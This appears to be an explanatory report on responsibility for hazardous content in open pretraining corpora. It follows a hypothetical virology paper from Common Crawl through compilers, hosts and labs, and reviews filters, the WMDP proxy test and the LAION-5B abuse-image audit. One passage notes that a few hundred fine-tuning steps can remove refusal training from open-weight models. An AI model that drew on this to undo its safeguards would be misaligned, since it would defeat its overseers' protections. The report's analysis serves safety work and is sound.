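# Who is responsible for hazardous content in open pretraining corpora

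## How a web page becomes training data, and who handles it on the way

A large language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining. A lab, meaning an organisation that trains models, runs the model over trillions of words and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. The text used for this is called the pretraining corpus. Labs collect some of it themselves, but others have usually handled much of it first. A crawler copies pages from the web, a compiler cleans them and publishes the result as a dataset, and a host stores the dataset and offers it for download. The lab then decides what to train on.

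Some of this text could help a person build a biological weapon or break into computers. Any of these parties could in principle find and remove it. Judging who should requires knowing what each party does with a document and how much each learns about where it goes next.

### One paper's route into a model

A hypothetical virology methods paper describes a laboratory technique for working with a virus in enough detail for another group to repeat it. Reviewers approved the paper, and a journal published it free to read. Vaccine researchers use it, but someone who wants to cause harm might also find it useful.

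The journal's web page will probably end up in Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) calls such web scrapes the base ingredient of most text corpora. Software copies the page, so nobody who runs the crawler reads the paper. The crawler's operator could set it to skip an address. The operator knows that people train models on the archive, but has no routine way to find out which models were trained on this page.

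Even if Common Crawl dropped the journal's page, the paper could still enter training data by other routes. PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, has an open-access section that *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) describes as explicitly licensed for text and data mining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus that includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, sent its own crawler to academic sites and paper repositories when it built its Olmo 3 models, and collected 238 million PDFs, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

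Next a compiler turns the raw pages into plain text. For *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus in many languages, the compilers first removed adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses and then stripped out the page code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the compilers of the earlier English corpus reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by extracting the text, removing duplicates and applying several rounds of quality rules. A blocklist of adult sites is very unlikely to include a virology journal, but once the compiler has the journal's papers as plain text, a computer can easily search them, so this is a natural stage to look for any kind of content.

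Olmo 3 has some of the best public records of how web documents are filtered. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion of them. Filtering out spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length, stray symbols, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The number of PDFs fell from 238 million to 108 million. A clean English research paper has a good chance of remaining in the dataset.

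One of the PDF steps came close to a check on content. The team used a language model to look for sensitive personal information on the first page of every document, and then to determine whether that type of document was meant for public circulation. This rule removes a bank statement but keeps a conference paper that names its authors and their employers. That is sensible for privacy, but it also keeps a paper on hazardous biology methods because the paper was published. Another program sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics. The steps that Ettinger and colleagues set out for web pages and PDFs do not include using either program, or any other, to search for dangerous methods.

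Better quality filtering can even make the paper more likely to end up in the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model released in November 2026. The company found that the standard web-cleaning rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its technical web collections, so it sorted pages into mathematics, code and science before cleaning and gave each group its own rules. This clearly helps a model's scientific ability, but it also keeps more methods sections.

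The compiler then uploads the corpus to a host such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. The host can scan the files, attach a warning or take them down, but it learns what they contain largely from the compiler's description. Longpre and colleagues warned in March 2024 that the documentation on such platforms may contain important omissions and errors. They also found that the scale of pretraining corpora often leaves the content "shallowly documented and understood".

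A published corpus can also differ from the text its own compilers train on. Kandpal and colleagues distribute the Common Pile in a fairly raw form. Before training their own models, they filtered it for language, toxic wording and personal data, and they published the cleaned version separately. Anyone who downloads the raw version has to repeat the cleaning or use the text uncleaned.

The lab first decides which sources to use, in what proportions, and how often to repeat them. Academic PDFs made up about a tenth of the text Ettinger and colleagues had available for pretraining and 13.6% of the text they used. In Beam's training, science and engineering text accounted for 24% of the tokens, and the model went through it about twice on average. Labs favor this kind of text, so the virology paper may make up a larger share of the final mix than it did of the crawl.

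The lab is also the first party in the chain that knows which model the paper will enter, what that model can do and who will get to use it. Little of this information reaches the earlier parties. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 27 models whose weights are public but whose training data and code mostly are not. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 models, adequately explained how they had acquired it for five, and met the standard for naming the public datasets in it for one. The criteria are strict, and some developers may have named a dataset or two without earning credit. Even so, the compiler of a corpus will rarely learn from these documents who trained on it.

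Mid-training, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls annealing, is a shorter stage after the main run that uses selected, higher-quality data. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main run and 100 billion in mid-training, with science PDFs making up about 5% of the mid-training mix. The lab has much less data to inspect at this stage, which is close to its last chance to leave the paper out. Once training ends, the lab can't remove what the model learned from the paper by deleting a file, because it is spread through the model's weights.

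The lab then releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can monitor requests, block some of them and withdraw the model. It can instead publish the weights, as Reflection AI did with Beam. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies.

People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Companies do this to adapt a model to their own documents, and it can also undo safeguards. A lab can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model keeps the underlying knowledge, and a user with the weights can train the refusal away. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make open models resist this and found that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently defeated them. This is the main reason to care about the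 corpus. A short round of fine-tuning can't uncover a method the model never learned, although an attacker who has the missing text can still try to teach it.

### What counts as hazardous content

Hazardous content is material that would give real help to someone attempting a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Corpus compilers built most of their filters to find other kinds of content.

Profanity is the oldest target of content filters. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model for phones, describes a filter that drops texts with too high a share of words from a public list of obscenities. An optional filter in C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, uses the same list. To detect toxic language more broadly, Kandpal and colleagues ran classifiers, models that estimate how likely each document is to belong to a category. They replaced email addresses, phone numbers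 and IP addresses with placeholders. They were stricter about copyright, leaving out whole sources whose licence information they could not trust. Illegal images, above all of child sexual abuse, are a separate matter because possessing them is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose.

The virology paper would pass all these checks because it contains no abusive language or private personal information, and its licence permits reuse. Recent filtering can have the same gap. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from Beam's corpus, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

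This is partly because the other targets are easier to specify. A search pattern can match a phone number, and someone can look up a document's licence. The virology paper is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and its text doesn't show how a reader will use it. How much it helps an attacker depends on what they already know, what equipment they have, and what they could have learned from a textbook anyway. For example, viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, are used in gene therapy, but *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) classes research on them as an emerging dual-use risk.

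Filtering is even harder for computer security, because defenders have to understand attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking skill when it overlaps so closely with defensive work. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered for biology, acknowledge that any real boundary leaves grey areas that can be exploited. They used an existing test as their target rather than trying to draw a boundary themselves.

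Filtering may work better on hazardous knowledge than on toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas a specific scientific fact comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can keep the model from learning it. They propose this hypothesis to reconcile their results with less encouraging work on toxicity.

### Three senses of "responsible"

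If a model trained on the paper later helps somebody carry out an attack, asking who is responsible could mean asking who contributed to the harm. The journal, the crawler, the compiler, the host, the lab and whoever fine-tuned the model all contributed, and the attacker contributed most.

The question could also be whose job it was to prevent the harm. A law, a contract or a public promise can give a party that job, and arguably so can being the only one in a position to act. Or the question could be who is liable, meaning whom a court can punish or order to pay.

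A party can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A corpus compiler may have contributed to a harm even though no one gave it the job of screening for hazards. A lab that promises to filter its data has taken on that job, but a court might find that the promise created no legal duty. Having only passed the material on can be a good defence against liability, but it does not rebut the charge of having contributed. When many parties each contribute a small share, it becomes difficult to hold any of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

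### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

To find out whether a filter worked, researchers need to test the model trained on the filtered data. If the questions asked directly for weapon-making instructions, the answer key would itself be hazardous. Li and colleagues avoided this problem with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and computer security.

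They sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary science, which a model should keep. The middle level, which the questions cover, is knowledge that leads to dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The highest is the dangerous material itself, which they kept out of the test. Specialists wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

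Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157 questions, but later work uses a smaller set. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), in a version revised after the test appeared, gives the total as 3,668. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 of these as biology and 408 as chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for computer security.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions without guessing and picks randomly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under this assumption, a score of 50% means the model can answer a third of the questions without guessing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives biology scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four open-weight models, which correspond to roughly 71% to 82% of questions answered without guessing.

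That assumption overrates the test, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and has the model rate each answer separately, so that it cannot compare them.

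To check whether the public test was a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure designed to remove hazardous knowledge from them. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, but it comes from only two models, and the private questions are also multiple-choice.

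None of this measures how much a model would help an attacker. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably knows too little to be much use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The person using it would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

Harder tests narrow the gap without closing it. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, a model must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Experts scored 21.1% and Beam scored 52%. Reflection AI treats this score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to complete a misuse attempt. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether a person would do better in the laboratory with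 the model's help.

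## Common Crawl and the corpora built from it

Common Crawl is a small California non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Most open text corpora start from its archive, so it is the earliest point at which one organisation could screen text for many models at once. Its staff have decided not to. Corpus builders filter the archive heavily, but mostly for things other than hazardous content.

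### How pages get into the archive

Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, reports a total of more than 300 billion pages, with 3–5 billion added each month. The latest crawl was smaller, fetching 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts in two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of those pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited.

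*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, gives the fullest account of how Common Crawl chooses its pages. It draws on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer, older interviews with its founder, and its public mailing list. The crawler works from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, several times more than one crawl covers. The software chooses among them by ranking web domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a person following links would reach a domain. Every other domain adds to the score 1 divided by the number of links between it and the domain being scored, so a direct link adds 1 and a route through one other site adds 1/2. Domains with high scores get into the crawl and have more of their pages copied. The software also gives priority to pages it has not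 fetched recently.

Many sites link to the large scientific publisher of the virology paper from the previous section, which raises the publisher's score, so the crawler takes many of its pages. The paper's subject has no effect on this score. Common Crawl never copies a whole site, so any one crawl may miss the paper, but each new crawl is another chance to pick it up.

Common Crawl's staff intervene manually only to deal with spam. In 2011 the organisation doubted that it should remove even spam, since people building spam filters would need examples. It changed its mind partly because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler. The director told Baack that a single such network could come to fill most of a crawl. Common Crawl also limits the size of each crawl, partly because including lower-ranked pages would bring in more junk.

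### Why Common Crawl leaves filtering to its users

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after leaving Google, and was its only funder for most of its history. He worried that Google's store of web data would give it a monopoly on innovation, and wanted small companies and researchers to have similar data. The organisation had one employee for a long time, and three when Baack collected data for the study in 2023. It began looking for outside donations that year.

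The policy on content follows from that purpose. The director gave the example of a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in some country and would get the wrong answer if Common Crawl had already removed it. The director therefore considered it "up to the downstream user to do content classification". Asked about language models, the director said that people who want to change what a model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

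The conditions attached to the data assign the work in the same way. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a new corpus built from the archive, notes that anyone may use the data free of charge for any purpose, including commercial use. Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC) says in its notes on a crawl from early 2026 that Common Crawl provides the data "as is" and that users are fully responsible for evaluating and filtering it, especially for AI. Users also take on the legal and ethical risks, and anyone who redistributes the data must pass these responsibilities on.

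Google made the C4 corpus from Common Crawl's archive in 2019. According to the documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, C4 has its own open licence but remains subject to Common Crawl's terms. A lab that downloads C4 therefore receives text that two organisations have handled, under terms that leave the lab to check it. Such terms can settle who is responsible for filtering and may reduce Common Crawl's liability, but Common Crawl still supplied the text.

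Baack concluded that the lack of curation was deliberate and that Common Crawl and AI builders share responsibility for the result. The evidence included builders' wide reliance on the archive. Of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of it, and most builders used a version that someone else had filtered. Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

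Baack recommends that builders filter for more kinds of harmful content, or choose a corpus whose compiler has done so, and that they fund independent intermediaries to keep filtered versions up to date. Baack also suggests that Common Crawl could leave its crawling unchanged but use its terms to require labs to credit the archive and document what they have done to prevent harmful outputs. Requiring credit would address the problem, described in the previous section, that compilers rarely learn who trained on their data. Baack was writing mainly about hate speech, pornography, bias and copyright, so applying the proposals to virology or computer security would require different expertise.

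Common Crawl has since developed closer ties with the people who train models. Common Crawl (2026) announced in July that it had joined Project Tapestry, an international effort to develop open-source AI, and would contribute its expertise in "responsible web data". Since April, it has offered parts of its archive through Hugging Face. These steps make it harder to describe the organisation as a neutral library that AI labs happen to use. Even in 2023, its crawl engineer told Baack that people working on language models outnumbered all its other users.

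### What the derived corpora filter out

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris (2026) lists nine corpora derived directly from Common Crawl and observes that their compilers treat the archive as ground truth and compete on filtering. Filters cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched. For hazardous content, it matters more that each compiler has to separately find and remove any fetched page they want to exclude.

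According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, C4's compilers dropped non-English pages, short lines, and lines that did not end in a punctuation mark. They also discarded any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. Oumi lists the English corpus at 305 gigabytes with the obscenity filter and 380 without it, so the word list alone removed about a fifth of the text.

C4's word list is a crude test that removes a lot of text. Baack cites research showing that it also removes harmless writing from LGBTQIA+ communities, because words that are abusive in some contexts are ordinary in others. The same research found thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents still in C4. Patents explain how to make or do something, and C4's rules don't check whether that thing is dangerous.

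Later compilers relied more on classifiers. To build Pile-CC, the non-profit lab EleutherAI extracted the text again from the raw pages, removed non-English text, and trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Reddit users had shared and upvoted. It chose the classifier's cut-off to get a corpus of the size it needed. DCLM, a later corpus and testbed for filtering methods, also uses a model to select for quality. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of filtering greatly improved the benchmark scores of models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, but removed 90% of the data.

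Some corpora also include text from outside Common Crawl. Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, combines web pages with academic publications, code, books and encyclopaedias, so it can contain a scientific paper that Common Crawl never collected.

The table below shows what would have to happen for each filter to remove a clearly written, openly licensed paper on a hazardous laboratory method.

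| Corpus | Main things its filters remove | What would remove the paper |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Other languages, short or unpunctuated lines, pages with an obscene word | An obscene word somewhere on the page |
| Pile-CC | Other languages, pages unlike those Reddit users upvoted | A style too far from popular web pages |
| RefinedWeb | Adult sites, using a list of 4.6 million addresses and keywords in the address | A mistaken entry on the list |
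| FineWeb | Duplicates, sexual content, text that fails quality rules | A low-quality copy, such as a badly extracted one |
| DCLM | Duplicates, text that a model scores as low quality | A low quality score |
| Common Pile | Sources with unclear licences, toxic text, personal data | A doubtful licence or a false alarm for toxicity |
| Atlantic-CC | Whatever a language model judges unsuitable under written instructions | Instructions that exclude it |

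The filters in the first six rows would remove the paper only by accident, because none of them targets biological or cyber hazards. Comparisons between corpora can obscure this gap. *CORTEX*, for example, compares five pipelines on twelve features but has a single row for "harmful content", which does not distinguish a filter for swearing from one for weapons.

Atlantic-CC, released in December 2026, uses language models to curate web pages instead. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the raw page alongside a plain-language description of useful training data, then either rewrites the page as clean text or discards it. Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so three much smaller models learn to imitate its decisions. They match its decisions 94.6% of the time and produced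 a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

This makes it much easier to ask for a hazard filter. A compiler could add a paragraph about dangerous laboratory methods to the instructions, whereas C4's compilers would have needed a list of words and RefinedWeb's a list of sites. But the small models might not follow that paragraph reliably. If one page in a thousand were hazardous, they could keep every hazardous page and still agree with the large model 99.9% of the time, so a compiler would have to measure performance on hazardous pages separately.

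The method also keeps far more of the web, yielding 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's method from the same pool of pages. Liang judges it by how well models trained on the result predict text, and it beats DCLM on that measure. But a filter as strict as DCLM's probably removes some hazardous pages by accident, and a looser one loses that protection unless its instructions exclude such pages.

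### One pipeline in numbers

*CuraWeb* (2026) gives document counts for the early steps of a typical pipeline. The compilers began with Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2024 and used a standard program to extract the main text of each page, without menus and advertisements. They then kept the documents that a small classifier rated more than 50% likely to be English.

Next they removed exact duplicates. A program computed a hash for each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and kept one document per hash. This reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two copies of the virology paper with different page headers would both remain after this step.

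The compilers then applied their first test related to content, based on each document's address. They combined public lists of spam and adult sites with their own rules and removed everything from those addresses. This removed about one document in eighteen and left 39.1 billion. The later stages select and sample documents for quality, variety and balance between subjects.

The compilers copied their early steps from DCLM and FineWeb so that others could compare the results fairly. This is good experimental practice, but a check missing from one well-known corpus therefore tends to be missing from the next. Baack similarly found that BigScience, an international project to build an open model, added a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because its model would otherwise have been hard to compare with earlier ones.

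A lab may then merge many such corpora. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin combined 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents, with most of the text coming from a handful of labs. Deduplicating across the datasets removed 2.13 trillion of the 25.25 trillion tokens. The team then sorted documents into 40 topics and five quality levels, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how often to sample each group for the best benchmark scores.

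Between those stages, the Marin team searched the entire collection for the answers to benchmark questions, since a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. The team looked for exact runs of 13 words that also appear in the benchmarks and removed every document flagged. The removed documents came to 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the total.

This is the best evidence from any of these pipelines that compilers can search a shared corpus for a rare, specified kind of text and remove it while losing little other data. Benchmark answers are much easier to find than hazardous methods, because the team has the exact wording to look for. But the topic labels would at least narrow the search, since a team that had already sorted its documents by subject could run a slower, more careful classifier on only the biology and computer security groups.

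### What the Microsoft audit looked for

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured how much harmful content remains after this sort of filtering. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to sort every page into one of three classes for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

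The classes depend on the page's purpose. A "toxic" page promotes harm or helps people commit it, a "topical" page discusses it neutrally, and a "safe" page has nothing to do with it. Mendu and colleagues wanted corpus compilers to remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones, because earlier tools treated an article on suicide prevention much like a page encouraging suicide.

Two specialists classified 491 pages by hand to check the model's labels. When the model labelled a page toxic, it was right 87% of the time, and it found 79% of the pages the specialists considered toxic. For illegal activities, both figures were 77%, but this result is quite uncertain because the hand-labelled set contained only 21 toxic pages of that kind.

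| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Topical, illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The filters worked reasonably well on their main target, toxic sexual pages. C4 had less than a quarter of the raw crawl's rate of these pages, and FineWeb had less than half. The rate of toxic pages about illegal activities hardly changed, while the share of topical pages about them doubled in C4 and quadrupled in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute the rise to quality filters that drop shopping sites, leaving a larger proportion of news, health and legal writing. Quality filtering could concentrate technical writing in the same way, including hazardous material.

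Hacking accounted for 33% of the toxic pages on illegal activities, and smuggling for 47%. If the share for hacking is similar in all three datasets, hacking pages make up between 0.2% and 0.3% of all pages, or about six million pages in a crawl the size of November's. This estimate is rough, and many of those pages may be of no practical use to an attacker.

None of the five categories covers biological or chemical weapons. Even if the team had added one, sorting pages by intent would miss most of the material that matters here. Intent helps identify abusive pages, but it is a poor guide to how much a page would help someone who wants to do harm. The team's examples of topical pages, which are the ones to keep, include tutorials on ethical hacking (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and an attacker can learn from the same tutorials. The virology paper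 promotes no harm and would probably count as safe.

The audit team released HarmFormer, a small classifier trained on 253,000 of the labelled pages, so that compilers could filter without paying for a large model. Others could use the same procedure for hazardous biology by having specialists label a few hundred pages, checking a large model against those labels, and training a small model to copy the large one. Finding the specialists would be the hard part, since judging a laboratory method takes more training than recognising pornography.

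### Who gets pages taken out

Pressure on Common Crawl to remove content has come from the content's owners. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, sent the organisation a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping publishers' sites and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). According to Baack, The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, had earlier pressed Common Crawl to remove its content from the archive.

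Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of their site that crawlers should avoid, and Common Crawl obeys it. By the time of Baack's study, the Times and Facebook were blocking most or all of their pages this way. Common Crawl now also links to an "Opt-Out Ledger" from its home page.

A publisher is well placed to make such demands because it knows which pages are its own, can identify them all by a web address, and has a legal claim and a financial reason to pursue it. Nobody is in that position with the virology paper. Its publisher put it online for anyone to read and reuse, and its authors want it cited. The people an attack might harm have the strongest interest in removing it, but they don't know it exists and would have no obvious legal claim if they did.

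The available tools suit publishers too. The crawl operator's policies take effect at the level of hosts and domains, which is why Paris studies the crawl at that level. Blocking a newspaper's domain removes the newspaper, but blocking a journal's domain to keep out one hazardous paper would also remove thousands of harmless ones, and other sites might still carry copies.

Even a successful removal request has a limited effect. Baack found that the compilers of popular filtered versions did not update their filters after publishing them. Deleting a page from Common Crawl today would not remove it from existing copies of C4 or undo its effect on models already trained on it.

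### The case for a complete archive

Common Crawl's argument from research value is strong for hate speech and spam, because people who study them need to see them as they occur on the web, and a curated archive would hide how common they are. The argument is weaker for hazardous methods. A vaccine researcher reads a virology paper on the journal's site, and a Common Crawl engineer has described the archive as not really useful for browsing. Removing the paper from the crawl would mainly affect people who analyse scientific text in bulk, and in biology many of them can use PubMed Central instead.

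The archive also serves many purposes, and a decision that suits one group of users may make it less useful to another. For toxic text, Baack suggests that a compiler can label pages and leave them in place, so that researchers can study them and labs can exclude them. This does not carry over well to hazardous content, because a public label such as "dangerous virology method" would help people who want to misuse the material find it. Removal has a milder version of the same problem, because anyone could compare the old and new releases of an open corpus to see what was removed. A compiler who wanted to screen for hazards might have to do it before the first release and keep the list private, which conflicts with the openness that makes these corpora useful.

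The third difficulty is that people disagree about what to remove. Baack found that AI builders had no widely adopted standard for how much harmful content, or what kind, is tolerable in pretraining data, and that what counts as offensive varies between cultures. What counts as hazardous biology varies less, since a technique works the same way in every country. The disagreement there is over how much a given text adds to what an attacker could already find, and a handful of staff who process billions of pages a month are badly placed to settle it. They could, however, apply a definition that specialists had written.

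These arguments defend the archive, but they are a much weaker defence of the corpora built from it. FineWeb, DCLM and Atlantic-CC exist for training models, and their compilers have already given up on completeness. Kandpal and colleagues followed a strict licence rule, yet the two models they trained performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing power. O'Brien and colleagues later tested the effect of also filtering text from DCLM for hazardous biology.

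## LAION-5B: illegal images found in an open dataset

In December 2023 an outside audit found links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, an open dataset that labs had used to train image generators. LAION, which compiled the dataset, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version eight months later. This is probably the best example so far of outsiders finding illegal content in a shared dataset and getting the dataset fixed.

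LAION is a German non-profit that builds open datasets. For LAION-5B, it collected image links from Common Crawl's archive, along with the short descriptions attached to the images on web pages, and used a model to discard pairs that did not match. The dataset contained 5.85 billion links with captions and a few estimates, such as how likely each image was to be explicit. It did not contain the images themselves, so a lab that wanted to train on them had to download them from the original sites. Stability AI helped fund the dataset, and the Stable Diffusion image generators were trained on parts of it.

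LAION's staff knew of the danger early on. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that sharing links to such images could be illegal, and that the team had tried to remove them but could not guarantee success. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway.

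### Matching images without viewing them

US law makes it a crime for most researchers to view or possess abuse images, so an auditor could not download a sample and look at it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied mainly on hashes, the short codes that CuraWeb's compilers used to find identical texts. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so it can also match a resized copy. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such images, uses both kinds, including Microsoft's perceptual hash, PhotoDNA (*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, 2024).

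In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), David Thiel explained how the audit worked. Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online technology. The team sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each image and compared it with known abuse images. When an image matched, the team passed its link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally view such material and could rule out false matches.

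The service accepted five links a second by default, so checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken 37 years. The team began with images that LAION's own software had rated as most likely to be explicit, then looked for others that resembled the confirmed ones. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass produced 27 matches. A search for similar images yielded 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. Those 88 were copies of 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

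Two further methods covered some of what PhotoDNA missed. The team compared exact hashes stored in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. It also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to look for uncatalogued abuse images, and sent the highest-scoring results to C3P.

Thiel's team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one for every 5.8 million links in the dataset. The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about half a percent of the dataset. It chose entries that looked suspicious, so these counts can't be scaled up to estimate a total for the whole dataset.

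The report called its count a significant undercount. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead, although a lab might have downloaded the images before the links died. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found. He also thought LAION could have caught every known image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION had instead used a model and a list of keywords to guess what each image showed.

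### Withdrawal and repair

LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before the report came out. It complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg rather than Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. But the audit began with a tip from someone who had already tried and failed to get action.

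To repair the dataset, LAION obtained hash lists from C3P, Thiel, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. LAION had already computed exact hashes of its images in early 2023, to detect anyone who swapped the image behind a link to corrupt a model. It could now compare those hashes with the lists without opening any suspect links.

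| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. The matches in the table add up to 2,861, presumably because some links were on more than one list. If so, at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list and would have been missed using the two charities' lists alone. LAION was already working with the IWF before the audit, but only 18 links matched the IWF's list. A compiler who checks a dataset against one reputable list and gets few matches therefore has only weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

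LAION presents 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links had probably gone dead. That is reasonable for images its partners already knew about, at least for exact copies, but the bound does not cover everything in the dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that in hash matching generally, a lack of matches reveals nothing about unknown images.

Releasing a cleaned version carried the risk already described for text corpora, that anyone could compare it with the old release and see what had been removed. If LAION had removed only the illegal entries, this comparison would have produced a directory of abuse images. Thiel had first hoped to clean the dataset, but came to think that it needed drastic changes because of this risk. LAION removed a much larger group of entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, most of them harmless, to hide the illegal links among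 millions of others.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released two versions of Re-LAION-5B. The less strict one leaves out 65 million entries, about 1.1% of the original. The stricter one leaves out 176 million, which removes most explicit images. Researchers have to state their affiliation to download either.

Someone compiling a text dataset could also remove harmless papers along with the hazardous ones, to avoid publishing a list of the hazardous ones. This would probably work less well for text, because anyone with the old copy could search the removed papers by subject.

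LAION could not clean copies of the dataset held by others. It urged labs to delete their copies or remove from them any entries that were not in the new version, but it could not check whether they did.

### What the host and the labs did

Hugging Face had offered the dataset for download. Before the report appeared, the company's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time searching for abuse images and had found none. The company later told 404 Media that it would have acted on the findings if LAION had not withdrawn the dataset first. It added that a dataset of links poses extra difficulties because the images are on other sites. Scanning only the uploaded files would not find them.

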